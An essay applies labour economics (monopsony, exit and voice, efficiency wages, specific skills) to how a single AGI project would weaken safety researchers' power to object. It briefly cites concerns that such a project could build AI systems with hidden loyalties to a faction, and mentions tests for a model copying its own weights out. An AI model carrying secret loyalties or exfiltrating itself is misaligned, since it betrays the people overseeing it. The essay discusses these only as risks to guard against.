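# Monopsony over Safety Expertise When One Organization Builds AGI

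## The question and the single-project scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and they employ safety researchers to find, measure, reduce and report the dangers of AI systems. A safety researcher who thinks their employer is taking an unacceptable risk can object and, if that fails, take the same skills to a competitor. Under some proposals and forecasts, a single project run by one public or private organization would replace these companies and build AGI with no rival at the frontier. What would happen to researchers' power to object if the only employer who wanted their skills were the one whose decisions they disputed?

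Very little writing addresses that question directly. The nearest material comes from labour economics, the theory of organizations, and a few papers on how a centralized AGI project might work.

### One buyer of labour

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. Joan Robinson introduced the word in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), though Thornton (2004), in *Retrospectives*, traces the coinage to the classicist B. L. Hallward, whom Robinson credited. The usual example is a remote town with one mill. If the owner cuts wages by a tenth, a spinner can accept the cut, move away, or give up spinning. Some workers will leave, but many will stay at the lower wage, and the owner keeps the savings.

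How much the owner can pocket depends on how many would go. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, give the standard result. Let *v* be the value that the last worker hired adds to output, *w* the wage, and *ε* the elasticity of labour supply, meaning the percentage of the workforce that leaves when this employer cuts the wage by one percent. A profit-maximizing employer will choose a wage at which

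(*v* − *w*) / *w* = 1 / *ε*.

With *ε* = 5, the gap is a fifth of the wage, so a worker who earns 100 adds 120 in value. If competitors are ready to hire everyone, *ε* is infinite and the gap disappears.

Company towns fit this story less well than their reputation suggests. In West Virginia in the early 1920s, 79 percent of coal miners lived in company-owned housing, but they moved easily. A one percent wage cut would have driven off at least two percent of a mine's workforce within a year and most of it eventually. Boal and Ransom report that employers could push wages down by only about five percent.

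Until 1976, a "reserve clause" in baseball players' contracts bound each player to one team, so the teams together behaved like a single employer. Players received less than half of the value they added, possibly as little as a seventh. Rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and each time salaries rose quickly. When the dominant league bought out or absorbed the rival, salaries usually fell by about half. After the clause ended, the gap between players' pay and the value they added shrank almost to nothing by 1989.

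Skill at testing the most advanced AI systems may be worth little where there are no such systems to test, much as a pitcher's arm is worth little outside baseball. This comparison is an inference, and safety researchers do have other work open to them. But it suggests examining how well their skills transfer to other jobs rather than how remote the workplace is, since remoteness mattered so little in the coalfields.

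The monopsony literature mostly studies pay, but for safety researchers other working conditions are more interesting. In *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, Naidu and Dube (2024) quote Milton Friedman's view that other employers protect an employee from coercion. They think this protection is weaker than Friedman supposed, because even in big cities in rich countries, a 10 percent wage cut would lead perhaps only 20 to 30 percent of workers to leave. In experiments they ran with Adam Reich, Walmart employees wanted fair treatment and predictable schedules more strongly when their wages were higher. In Naidu and Dube's model, a monopsonist provides too little of any benefit that workers want more as their wages rise. The freedom to tell a manager that a product is unsafe may be such a benefit, which is a natural guess, but the Walmart data don't measure it.

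### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that members of a failing organization, or customers of a failing firm, can respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay in contact and try to change things by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. A researcher who resigns over a rushed release uses exit, and one who files a written objection and stays uses voice. A researcher who resigns and publicly explains why uses both.

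Hirschman argued that exit affects voice in two opposing ways. The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a manager who ignores a complaint risks losing the person who made it, a threat that works best when that person has somewhere to go. But easy exit also weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality leave first and stop complaining. Where exit is hard, as with a monopoly, unhappy members have more reason to speak, and the organization has more reason to build channels for hearing them.

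The effect of having a single project is not immediately clear. More of the worried researchers would stay and object from inside, but each would have less leverage when objecting. How much less depends on the researcher's outside option, meaning the best position they could get if they left.

### What a safety researcher can hold up

The power to object matters only if there are decisions it could affect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes in unusual detail the safety work that a project under direct US government control would involve. It draws on interviews with specialists and on the published safety policies of AI companies.

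The work begins with evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers. In the proposal, technical teams report results at fixed intervals, whenever a model shows an ability from a list drawn up in advance, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In September 2025, OpenAI's policy already called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

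Results inform decisions about whether to stop or continue development. Hastings-Woodhouse wants defined risk thresholds beyond which development halts, and a way for technical staff as well as leaders to call an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, the project would need a safety case, a structured argument that the next step is acceptably safe, before training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Researchers could therefore delay a training run by reporting a bad result or by declining to endorse a safety case they do not believe. They could also dispute where the thresholds are set, how widely staff may use an unreleased model, and how much research the project delegates to AI systems.

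All this is a proposal, and the company policies behind it leave much to judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would place a model at the fourth of its safety levels. Loose thresholds make the researcher's position more important, because somebody has to decide whether an ambiguous result counts, and the project's managers will often have a preferred answer. The same paper gives a more basic reason to care about silence among staff, which is that the technical teams working directly with the models will be the first to know of a new danger, and everyone above them will learn of it only if those teams report it. The plan therefore includes protected channels for dissent.

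### How a single project could come about

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares three kinds of Western developer: large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led project of allied states. Any of the three could end up as the only developer.

A government could create a single project by decree. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one legal route, the Defense Production Act, which allows the executive to compel companies to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government claimed most of the computing power needed for frontier training, it might in effect ban such training elsewhere without formally nationalizing any company.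 Whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is contested.

An international consortium is a second route. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, models one on Intelsat, the body that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and partner governments would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further. Such proposals generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project, so a single employer for frontier safety researchers would be part of the design.

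The remaining routes to a single project are commercial. Training costs could rise until companies merge, or one company could pull so far ahead that the others cease to matter, most plausibly by using its own AI systems to speed up its research. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines both possibilities and finds neither inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs, so a second has reason to enter. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a merger. To counter a runaway leader, they suggest outside oversight or a duty to sell somewhat weaker models to competitors. They add that a government can be deeply involved through contracts and partnerships while leaving several companies in place.

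How the single project comes about matters to the people it employs. If one company pulls ahead, a dissatisfied researcher could still take a job at a former rival, but would work on older systems there. If a government or consortium forbids frontier work elsewhere, even that option becomes more limited.

### The 2026 debate on nationalization

No single project exists in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete in the United States, and Chinese developers are some months behind. But American politicians now discuss state ownership more openly. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. That debate has begun, but it is mostly about whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

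Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that President Trump said in early June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent stake in each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 percent stake.

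Others went beyond shares and argued for nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become national laboratories if investors abandon them.

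Opponents gave different reasons. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted equity stakes as "soft" nationalization and argued that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), attacked the hypocrisy of Republicans who had called Democrats socialists. An essay in Lawfare opposed the Manhattan Project model itself, arguing that secretive, centralized development concentrates power and loses public trust.

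Meanwhile, the government found it could influence a company it did not own. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's hacking ability and a shortage of computing power. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that no law gave the White House authority to block the release.

Most of these ideas would leave several employers, since a five percent stake in each of five companies does not merge them. Common ownership on a larger scale might matter more. A government that owned half of every major developer could discourage them from hiring one another's dissidents, much as baseball's owners once agreed not to compete for players. Nobody in the debate has proposed that. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let unhappy researchers leave for the remaining private labs,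 if those labs can still pay more. Their plan therefore depends on other employers, which a single project would eliminate.

### One Western project or several

The fullest comparison of the two arrangements is still the 2024 note by Hadshar and Davidson. It covers only Western projects, so a Chinese competitor exists in both cases. That matters a lot for strategy but little for employment, because a Western safety researcher in a dispute with the US project could hardly leave for its Chinese counterpart.

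The main attraction of centralizing is that it would ease the pressure on companies to hurry and skimp on safety for fear of being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single Western project would ease it by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without merging them. Competition also has benefits, since it gives companies reasons to scrutinize rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. Those reasons also lead companies to hire safety researchers, so a merger might reduce demand for their work as well as the pressure to hurry. Pooled computing power could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, or it could prompt China to centralize and speed up too.

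The drawback of a single project is concentrated power. The project would have more resources than any one competitor has now, less commercial reason to sell access to its best systems, and closer ties to the US government. Hadshar and Davidson also expect fewer actors with both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A rival developer has both, because it employs people who can tell when a claim about a model is implausible and it gains when a competitor's failings come out. Journalists and legislators have the incentive but mostly lack the expertise. Hadshar and Davidson warn that, at the extreme, a small group could seize permanent control, partly because a single project could probably more easily build AI systems with secret loyalties to one person or faction without detection. Formal checks and balances could help, but they would rest on policy, and a project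 with enough power might drop them.

Their argument is about outsiders, but it also has an implication for insiders that they do not draw out. With the rival laboratories gone, most of the people able to recognize malpractice would work for the project. Their reports would matter more, and they would have fewer places to work after making them.

Hadshar and Davidson call their analysis a rough note. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably do net harm because it concentrates power, but they are not confident in this and warn readers against being confident that centralizing would be good. They say they could be wrong if several projects can't be protected from theft, if regulation of racing fails, if China doesn't speed up, or if someone designs a single project with effective checks. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and a reader with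 a much higher estimate could weigh the same considerations and favour one project. They are more confident that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the gap between one project and several.

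## How outside options determine the power to object

A single employer's power usually shows first in what it pays. Solved for the wage, the markdown formula from the mill-town example becomes

*w* = *v* × *ε* / (1 + *ε*).

The wage is a fraction of the value *v* that the last worker adds, and the fraction shrinks as workers become less ready to leave over pay. Alan Manning argued in *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) that employers in general have some power to pay less than *v*, because nobody can seriously believe that a one-cent pay cut would make every worker leave at once. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) collects later estimates of *ε*. Most lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2, and at 2 the formula puts the wage at two-thirds of *v*.

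Caldwell and colleagues also break *ε* into parts. A raise draws some people from competing employers, some who were not working, and some who would otherwise have overlooked the job. An employer with no competitors cannot draw the first group, so its staff respond less to pay. An employer's power also depends on how good its staff think their other options are, so a firm with many competitors can still have power over them, and a very large firm can have little. A single AGI project would have little power over a safety researcher who would be just as happy in medical statistics.

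Lower pay would not matter much for safety. If the single project paid its researchers a third less than the value they add, most would probably still live comfortably, and the project would have more money for computers. Safety depends more on how much a researcher would lose by angering her managers, which can't be judged from her salary alone. A highly paid researcher with no good alternative would lose more by objecting than a modestly paid one who has a good alternative.

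### What a researcher stands to lose

Economists say that a worker earns a rent from her job if losing it would leave her worse off, because she cannot find an identical one at no cost. Manning (2010), in *Imperfect Competition in the Labour Market*, notes that her employer also earns a rent if it would be worse off when she leaves. He writes that the ideal way to measure these rents would be to end jobs at random and record what each side lost, but no one is going to run that experiment. Even common skills can produce rents. Manning takes up Edward Lazear's idea that all skills are general but employers want them in different mixtures, so few employers want exactly the skills of a person with an unusual mixture. Lazear was not writing about AI, but his idea fits someone who combines machine learning with the habits of an accident investigator.

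To see how large the researcher's job rent is, one needs a theory of how she and the project divide what they produce together. The usual one is Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. Let *M* be the value the two create together and *F* the value the project would get without her. Together they have *M* − *F* to share. She will not accept less than *V*<sub>out</sub>, the worth to her of her outside option, so the surplus they really bargain over is *M* − *F* − *V*<sub>out</sub>. She gets a share *β* of it, between 0 and 1, that depends on how strong a bargainer she is. Her job is then worth

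*V*<sub>in</sub> = *V*<sub>out</sub> + *β*(*M* − *F* − *V*<sub>out</sub>).

Now suppose she thinks a training run should wait. Let *b* be the worth she puts on the safer decision, in the same units as the job (roughly, how much pay she would give up to get it). Let *s* be the chance that her objection works, and *q* the chance that the project dismisses her for making it. She gains by objecting if

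*s* × *b* > *q* × (*V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub>).

The right-hand side is her expected loss, which sets the threshold for objecting. Substituting the bargain into it gives *qβ*(*M* − *F* − *V*<sub>out</sub>), so each unit reduction in her outside option raises the threshold by *qβ*.

The closest published work on this condition concerns harassment, so applying it to AI researchers is an inference. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) adapts Boone and Van Ours's model of workplace injuries. In the adapted model, a harassed worker weighs possible compensation and an end to the harassment against the chance that the firm retaliates by firing her, leaving her to find another job or live on unemployment benefits. Complaints about worse harassment are more likely to succeed, so she complains only when the harassment is severe enough. Higher unemployment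 or lower benefits raise that threshold, a prediction supported by the pattern of complaints in the United States.

A researcher whose objection stops a dangerous training run gets the safer decision she wanted, even if the project fires her the next day. This gives her an advantage over the office worker, who gains nothing from better behaviour in the office once she has lost her job.

### An invented example

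In an example with invented numbers, *β* = 0.5, *M* − *F* = 110 and *q* = 0.3, meaning that the project dismisses three in ten objectors. With rival employers nearby, a safety researcher's outside option is worth 90. With only one employer, it is worth 30, because she would have to leave frontier safety work. The table also includes a project that has no rivals but still pays her what she earned when it had some.

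| | Rival employers | One employer, pay renegotiated | One employer, pay kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of her outside option | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Worth of her job | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Her job rent | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Threshold for objecting | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| What the project loses if she goes | 10 | 40 | 10 |

When the rivals disappear and the project renegotiates her pay, the value of her job falls by 30, but her outside option falls by 60. She now has four times as much to lose, and the threshold rises from 3 to 12. If the project leaves her pay alone, she is better off, but the threshold rises twice as much, to 21, because no pay cut offsets part of the fall in her outside option.

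How serious a worry must be before she raises it depends on the chance that her objection succeeds. If one objection in ten succeeds, she speaks up when the safer decision is worth more than 30 to her if there are rival employers, more than 120 if there is only one employer, and more than 210 if there is only one and she has kept her old pay. Someone who believes the next run could kill millions of people would probably object in all three cases. The concerns that go unspoken are moderate ones and ones that are hard to prove, such as an odd test result that might be noise. An early sign of danger in a new model could easily look like that.

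Managers may also change their behavior when workers don't object. Dahl and Knepper extend their model to a firm that knows its workers' average threshold for complaining, but not each individual's. When that threshold rises, the firm allows more severe harassment because it can go further before anyone reports it. At a single AGI project, managers who learned that nobody objects to small departures from a safety plan could make more of them without intending harm, so a lack of objections from the safety team would be poor evidence that their decisions were good.

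The last row of the table points the other way. After a renegotiation the project pays the researcher much less than she is worth to it, so it would lose 40 by firing her. Its managers ought to be slower to do so, and *q* should fall. If *q* fell to 0.075, the threshold would be back at 3. Treating *q* as fixed is therefore a weakness, and letting it vary makes the case of kept pay look worst, because there the researcher has 70 to lose and the project only 10.

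### Would a single project keep salaries up?

Ordinary bargaining theory predicts that workers' pay falls when their alternatives get worse. Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller (2019) tested this prediction in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, using four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not others. They calculate that Nash bargaining implies a wage increase of 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. The measured increase was under one cent, and the data rule out anything above three. It was no larger among workers with low pay or a high risk of long unemployment.

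The Austrian reforms changed unemployment benefits, but the alternative a safety researcher usually has in mind is a job with another employer. Jäger and colleagues point out that their result fits models in which offers from competing employers, not unemployment, set the terms of a bargain. A single project would remove those offers, so baseball, where salaries usually dropped after a rival league disappeared, is the better comparison.

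People compare their pay with their co-workers', which would also keep salaries from falling all the way. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of a large American retailer where quitting depended only weakly on wages elsewhere and strongly on the pay of close co-workers. A project that took over several companies' staff would find it awkward to cut some salaries and not others. It might keep existing staff on their old terms and offer newcomers less, which would leave its most experienced researchers with the most to lose.

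The choice of *β* = 0.5 may also be too high. Drawing on research into how firms share their gains with staff, Jäger and colleagues estimate workers' bargaining power at about 0.1. Safety researchers may well have more than the average Austrian worker, but with 0.1 in the invented example, the threshold is 0.6 with rivals and 2.4 with one employer. A weak bargainer earns little more than her outside option, so she has little to lose by objecting. If the project kept paying her what she had earned among rivals, the threshold would be 18.6. The danger of generous pay with no alternative holds under almost any assumption about bargaining power, while the danger after a renegotiation depends heavily on that assumption.

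### High pay without job security

A job that pays far more than the alternative makes people careful, and some employers pay well for that reason. The classic account is Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). Employers cannot watch their workers all the time. If a fired worker could start an identical job the next morning, she would lose nothing by being fired, so she would slack. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the going rate, to give its workers something to lose. When every firm does this, labour becomes expensive and firms hire fewer people. Unemployment then becomes the penalty for slacking, because a fired worker has to wait for another job. Economists call pay above the going rate for such reasons an efficiency wage.

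In their model, a worker makes the effort if

*q*(*V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub>) ≥ *e*,

where *q* is the rate at which the firm catches and fires a slacker and *e* is the effort she saves by slacking. The same product, the risk of dismissal times the job rent, decides whether a safety researcher objects. An employer that enlarges it gets more diligent staff and quieter ones, whether or not it wanted the quiet.

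A job rent meant to deter slacking can deter objecting even more, because objecting is easier to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that effort costs a worker 5 and the firm catches one slacker in ten. To keep her working, it must give her a job rent of at least 50. If the firm dismisses three in ten workers who openly object to a decision, a rent of 50 means she expects to lose 15 by objecting, so she will object only if doing so is worth more than that to her. That expected loss is three times what she would face for slacking, even if the employer only wanted honest work.

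A single AGI project would have legitimate reasons to pay high salaries. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that firms pay more where misconduct does more damage or is harder to catch. Both conditions apply to an employee who could copy the weights of the world's most advanced model or plant a flaw in its training. High salaries are a sensible defence against bribery and theft, and a security-minded government might insist on them. But they would also give researchers more to lose by saying that the project is going too fast.

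Protection against dismissal changes a researcher's power to object more than a change in pay does. At a salary of 100 and an outside option of 30, she would face a threshold of 3.5 if the project dismissed one objector in twenty. That is close to the 3 she had among rivals, and she would keep her salary. Cutting her pay to 40 would also give a threshold of 3 at the old risk of dismissal, but few researchers would welcome the cut. So a proposal to pay safety staff generously needs a rule about who may fire them, and on what grounds. Pay at civil-service levels, which Schneier and Sanders want for nationalized AI companies, would lower job rents, but the project would lose some researchers.

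A project is unlikely to volunteer a financial cushion for researchers who lose their jobs. In the model, firms offer the smallest unemployment benefits the law allows, because with higher benefits they would have to pay higher wages to keep workers diligent. This holds even when workers are very averse to risk and would gain a lot from the insurance. Similarly, a safety researcher would object more freely if she could count on severance pay, so an employer that prefers quiet has a reason to keep it small.

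Deferred pay further weakens a worker's power to object. Shapiro and Stiglitz treat a wage that rises over time as a bond. The worker gives up money early and gets it back later if she has behaved, so the firm has an incentive to fire her just before it has to pay. The firm's reputation with future applicants restrains it, but they may not know its record or may be unable to tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. Shares that vest only after years of service have the same structure. Reputation would restrain a single project less, since applicants who wanted to do frontier safety work would have nowhere else to apply.

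Shapiro and Stiglitz thought that their kind of unemployment mattered most in lower-paid, blue-collar jobs, so their theory has limits when applied to well-known researchers, who rarely face serious hardship. But they allow that other losses from dismissal, including the loss of skills useful only in that job, can discipline workers even without unemployment. They also note that workers in their model carry no stigma after being fired, because all workers are identical. Real employers do look at a person's history, which adds to the loss. However, anyone who expects to leave soon has less to protect. A researcher who thinks AI systems will take over her job within two years might speak more freely than one who is counting on a twenty-year career.

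Employers may also notice which candidates have better alternatives. Caldwell and colleagues combine efficiency wages with monopsony in a model where workers have different outside options, and each makes the effort only if her wage exceeds her own outside option by a fixed premium. If the firm can see those options before hiring, it turns away people who would accept the wage but whose alternatives are too good for them to make the effort at that wage. By the same logic, a project that wants compliance would prefer a recent graduate to an equally able professor on leave from a permanent chair. Managers could select this way without planning to, just by preferring candidates who seem committed.

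### When influence is the reason to stay

Many safety researchers take a job partly for the influence it gives them. Suppose one researcher values that influence at 20 and could not get it from any other employer. Her match with the project is then worth 20 more, and the project can pay her less because it knows how much she wants to be there. In the invented example with one employer, her job is now worth 80 to her, with 60 in pay and 20 in influence. She would lose 50 by leaving, which raises the threshold for objecting from 12 to 15. If her pay had stayed at 100, the threshold would be 27.

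When there are rival companies, the same desire for influence doesn't make her less independent. If another developer also has training runs she can question, she can have that influence there too, so her outside option also rises by 20 and the threshold stays at 3. With a single project, only one employer could give her that influence or take it away.

Her threat to quit also becomes less credible. She will quit over a reckless decision only if it makes staying worse than leaving. When rival employers exist, the decision has to reduce the job's value to her by more than 10. When there is only one employer and leaving means losing influence, the threshold rises to 50, or to 90 at the old salary. A manager who knows this can discount her threat.

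Mission also raises *b*, the value she places on the safer decision. Even if she cares only about preventing catastrophe, she has to weigh this decision against later ones. Suppose an objection today has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of getting her dismissed, and that in a year there will be a decision five times as important, on which she would again have a 10% chance of success. Objecting now is worth 0.1*b* to her, and the influence she risks is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 5*b*, or 0.15*b*, so she stays quiet out of concern for safety alone. If a rival company would give her similar influence over equally important decisions, most of her reason for silence disappears.

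A researcher who holds back an objection to save her influence for a bigger decision can repeat that reasoning next year, when an even bigger decision may be ahead. Influence she never uses has no effect, so she should count future influence only to the extent that she expects to use it. She could guard against repeated delay by deciding in advance which result would make her object, and telling a colleague.

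Government officials face the same choice between staying and resigning. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman observed that Americans in public office were extremely reluctant to resign in protest against policies they opposed. More recent experience is mixed. Clark (2022) reviewed essays published after the 2016 election on whether lawyers and officials should remain in the Trump administration, including one in which the philosopher David Luban warned sternly about the risks of remaining. Clark counts more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle, many of them in coordination with others, and finds that joint threats by powerful officials had the most force. Government lawyers can also practise law elsewhere, whereas a safety researcher who left the only AGI project could not practise her speciality anywhere else.

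### Having no way out

The reasoning above concerns one person calculating alone. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder have built a similar model of a citizen and a government. In their model, protest has no power if the citizen cannot leave. The government takes something from the citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen and the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss. Their example is the Wallenberg family, who controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad.

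Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that these models leave out how people come to act together, which it treats as the heart of politics. The models assume that a group has already organized itself, or that it never needed to. Schoppa argues that having no exit can itself lead people to organize. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold and nobody can get it elsewhere, many people become much worse off at once, and each has reason to expect the others to protest too. We should therefore expect leaders to respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all. Leaders are least likely to respond in between, where leaving is easy enough that the people who would have organized a protest go, but too hard for the threat of exit to worry the leaders.

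It isn't obvious where a single AGI project would fall in this range. The invented outside option of 30 is a middle case, in which researchers can leave but lose a lot by doing so, and only a few of the most determined go. Those who stay can tell themselves that they could still leave if things got really bad. If a government banned frontier work elsewhere and also restricted what former staff could do, researchers would be closer to having no way out, and that might push them to act together. That would be an odd reason to welcome the restrictions, because each researcher would also lose more by objecting.

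Managers can exploit the middle zone as well. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman as observing that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want limited opportunities for exit for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable." A single project could find its sharpest critic a university fellowship, which would give her an excellent outside option and remove her from the project. The bargaining model doesn't capture this, because in it a better outside option always helps the objector. A better option does make it easier for her to speak, but if it leads her to leave first, the project may receive less criticism than before.

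### The price of hiring safety-minded people

A researcher's influence inside the project also depends on what the project concedes to get her to join. *It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a project can recruit a utilitarian while conceding almost nothing. A utilitarian, in the post's sense, judges an action by how much better it makes the world than the alternative would. An AI company wants some safety-minded staff because they make it look responsible to the public and to governments. Each of them cares about the "safety premium", the post's term for what the company gives up for safety because that person joined.

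The company can improve its reputation by offering each of these people a tiny concession, even if it values that improvement at less than the concessions that enough of them would demand. Each utilitarian compares joining with not joining. If she refuses, she gets no concession, and if she accepts, the world is slightly safer, so they all accept. The title adapts cryptocurrency folklore about buying up a currency for next to nothing. If a buyer credibly commits to taking over a majority of the coins, the coins are about to become worthless, so every owner will sell at any price above zero.

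The post calls itself a joke article that captures a true dynamic. Its evidence is a personal impression of people who took jobs at AI companies and gave utilitarian excuses, with no data to support the claim that they never produced measurable safety improvements. It also assumes that these people could always find comparable work at a company not racing to build AI, so salary plays no part. Still, the argument is logically sound for people who each reason separately. In bargaining terms, the company makes a final offer to someone whose alternative, measured in safety, is zero, which is the same as giving her a *β* of zero.

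A commenter replied that the argument assumes only one AI company. If there are several and they do not form a trust, they have to bid against each other for the same researchers, much as competing bakers have to undercut each other while a single baker could charge nearly what the bread is worth to the customer. Suppose that, to get a respected team, one company would make safety concessions worth up to 50 to it, and another would make concessions worth up to 40 to it. The first company has to offer just above 40 to win. If the two merge, the offer drops to almost nothing. The reply is right about competition, so the joke describes a single project better than the present industry.

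Bidding works only under some conditions. Researchers have to compare companies' safety concessions as well as their salaries, or the companies will compete on money and leave their safety practices alone. The companies must also want more suitable researchers than there are, because many willing applicants drive the premium down however many employers there are. And the companies must compete with one another. Manning recalls a study of New Haven employers in the mid-twentieth century who had an implicit understanding not to poach one another's workers. Caldwell and colleagues cite documented cases of technology companies colluding over pay, and say that nobody knows how common it is.

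## Where safety researchers can go now, and what a single project would remove

In the invented example, a safety researcher's outside option was 90 when she had rival employers and 30 when she had none. How far a real researcher's option would fall depends on which of her skills other employers want. A bank or a drug company may hire her if she can make training code run faster, but if her skill is finding out whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning from testers, she needs an employer that has such a model.

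### General and specific skills

The standard account of this difference comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964). General training makes a worker more productive in many firms, and specific training makes her more productive only in the firm that provides it. Suppose a worker adds 100 to any firm's output, and training raises that to 140. If the training is general, competitors will bid her wage up to 140. Her employer can't recover the cost, so she pays for the training herself, usually by accepting low wages while she learns. If the training is specific, she would still add only 100 elsewhere, and her employer can keep her by paying slightly more than that. Becker expected the two of them to share the gain, because an employer who kept all 40 would give her no financial reason to stay and would lose its investment if she left.

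A skill can change from general to specific when the employers who want it merge. Several companies now want people who can test frontier models, and their competing offers push a tester's pay towards what she adds. If those companies became a single project, her skill would have one buyer and the extra 40 would be open to bargaining, even though she would be as good at her work as before. People who expected this might not spend years acquiring the skill.

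Most safety researchers have some skills of each kind. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, did his doctorate on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. A university can do much of that work on models that anyone can download. At DeepMind, he worked on post-training science and alignment stress testing, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from the safety research training programme MATS. That work is most useful on the newest models, which only their developers have.

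A safety researcher's general skills should be enough to earn a living, at least for now. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some AI researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building models. If they are right, the market for machine learning engineers, which is the safety researcher's fallback, could weaken at about the time a single project formed.

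### What happened when hospitals merged

Hospitals are a good place to study what happens to specialists when employers combine, because they employ both pharmacists and laundry workers, who may have very different job options elsewhere. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2019) studied US hospital mergers between 2000 and 2010, comparing wage growth in areas with mergers to growth over the same years in areas without them. The comparison included every hospital in an area, even those that didn't merge, because they can also offer smaller raises when fewer employers compete for their staff.

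To measure how much a merger reduced competition, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the employers' percentage shares of jobs. One employer with every job scores 10,000, and five equal employers score 2,000. When employers with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

Among the 25 percent of hospital mergers that increased employer concentration the most, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by an average of 2,764 points. Two hospitals that each had about 37 percent of an area's hospital jobs would produce a rise of that size by merging.

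Only that top quarter of the 84 mergers had a detectable effect on wages. In *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth*, a summary of their published study for Microeconomic Insights, Prager and Schmitt estimate that nursing and pharmacy staff earned 6.8 percent less over the four years after the merger than they otherwise would have. Skilled staff outside medicine, such as employee benefits staff, earned 4.0 percent less. Both groups lost more than a quarter of their normal wage growth. Prager and Schmitt found no loss among cafeteria and laundry workers, whose skills are useful to many other kinds of employer.

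Nearly half of the hospital mergers in the period joined hospitals in different areas. These mergers did not affect local competition, and wages did not change after them. The pay losses after other mergers were therefore probably due to reduced competition, not just to the cost-cutting that new managers often bring. Strong unions also reduced the losses, which suggests that bargaining power mattered.

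The study supports the claim that a dominant employer hurts specialists most, but the evidence has limitations. The three groups differ in education as well as specialization. Benefits staff lost more than half as much as pharmacists did, even though their skills seem fairly portable. The data also lack comprehensive wages for doctors, whose pay might have shown the effect most clearly.

A single AGI project would concentrate employment far more than these hospital mergers did. If five companies with equal numbers of frontier safety researchers became one, the index would go from 2,000 to 10,000, a rise nearly three times the average in the top quarter of hospital mergers. After a local hospital merger, a pharmacist can still apply to a drugstore chain or move to another city. The hospital figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss, which could be closer to the one baseball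 players suffered.

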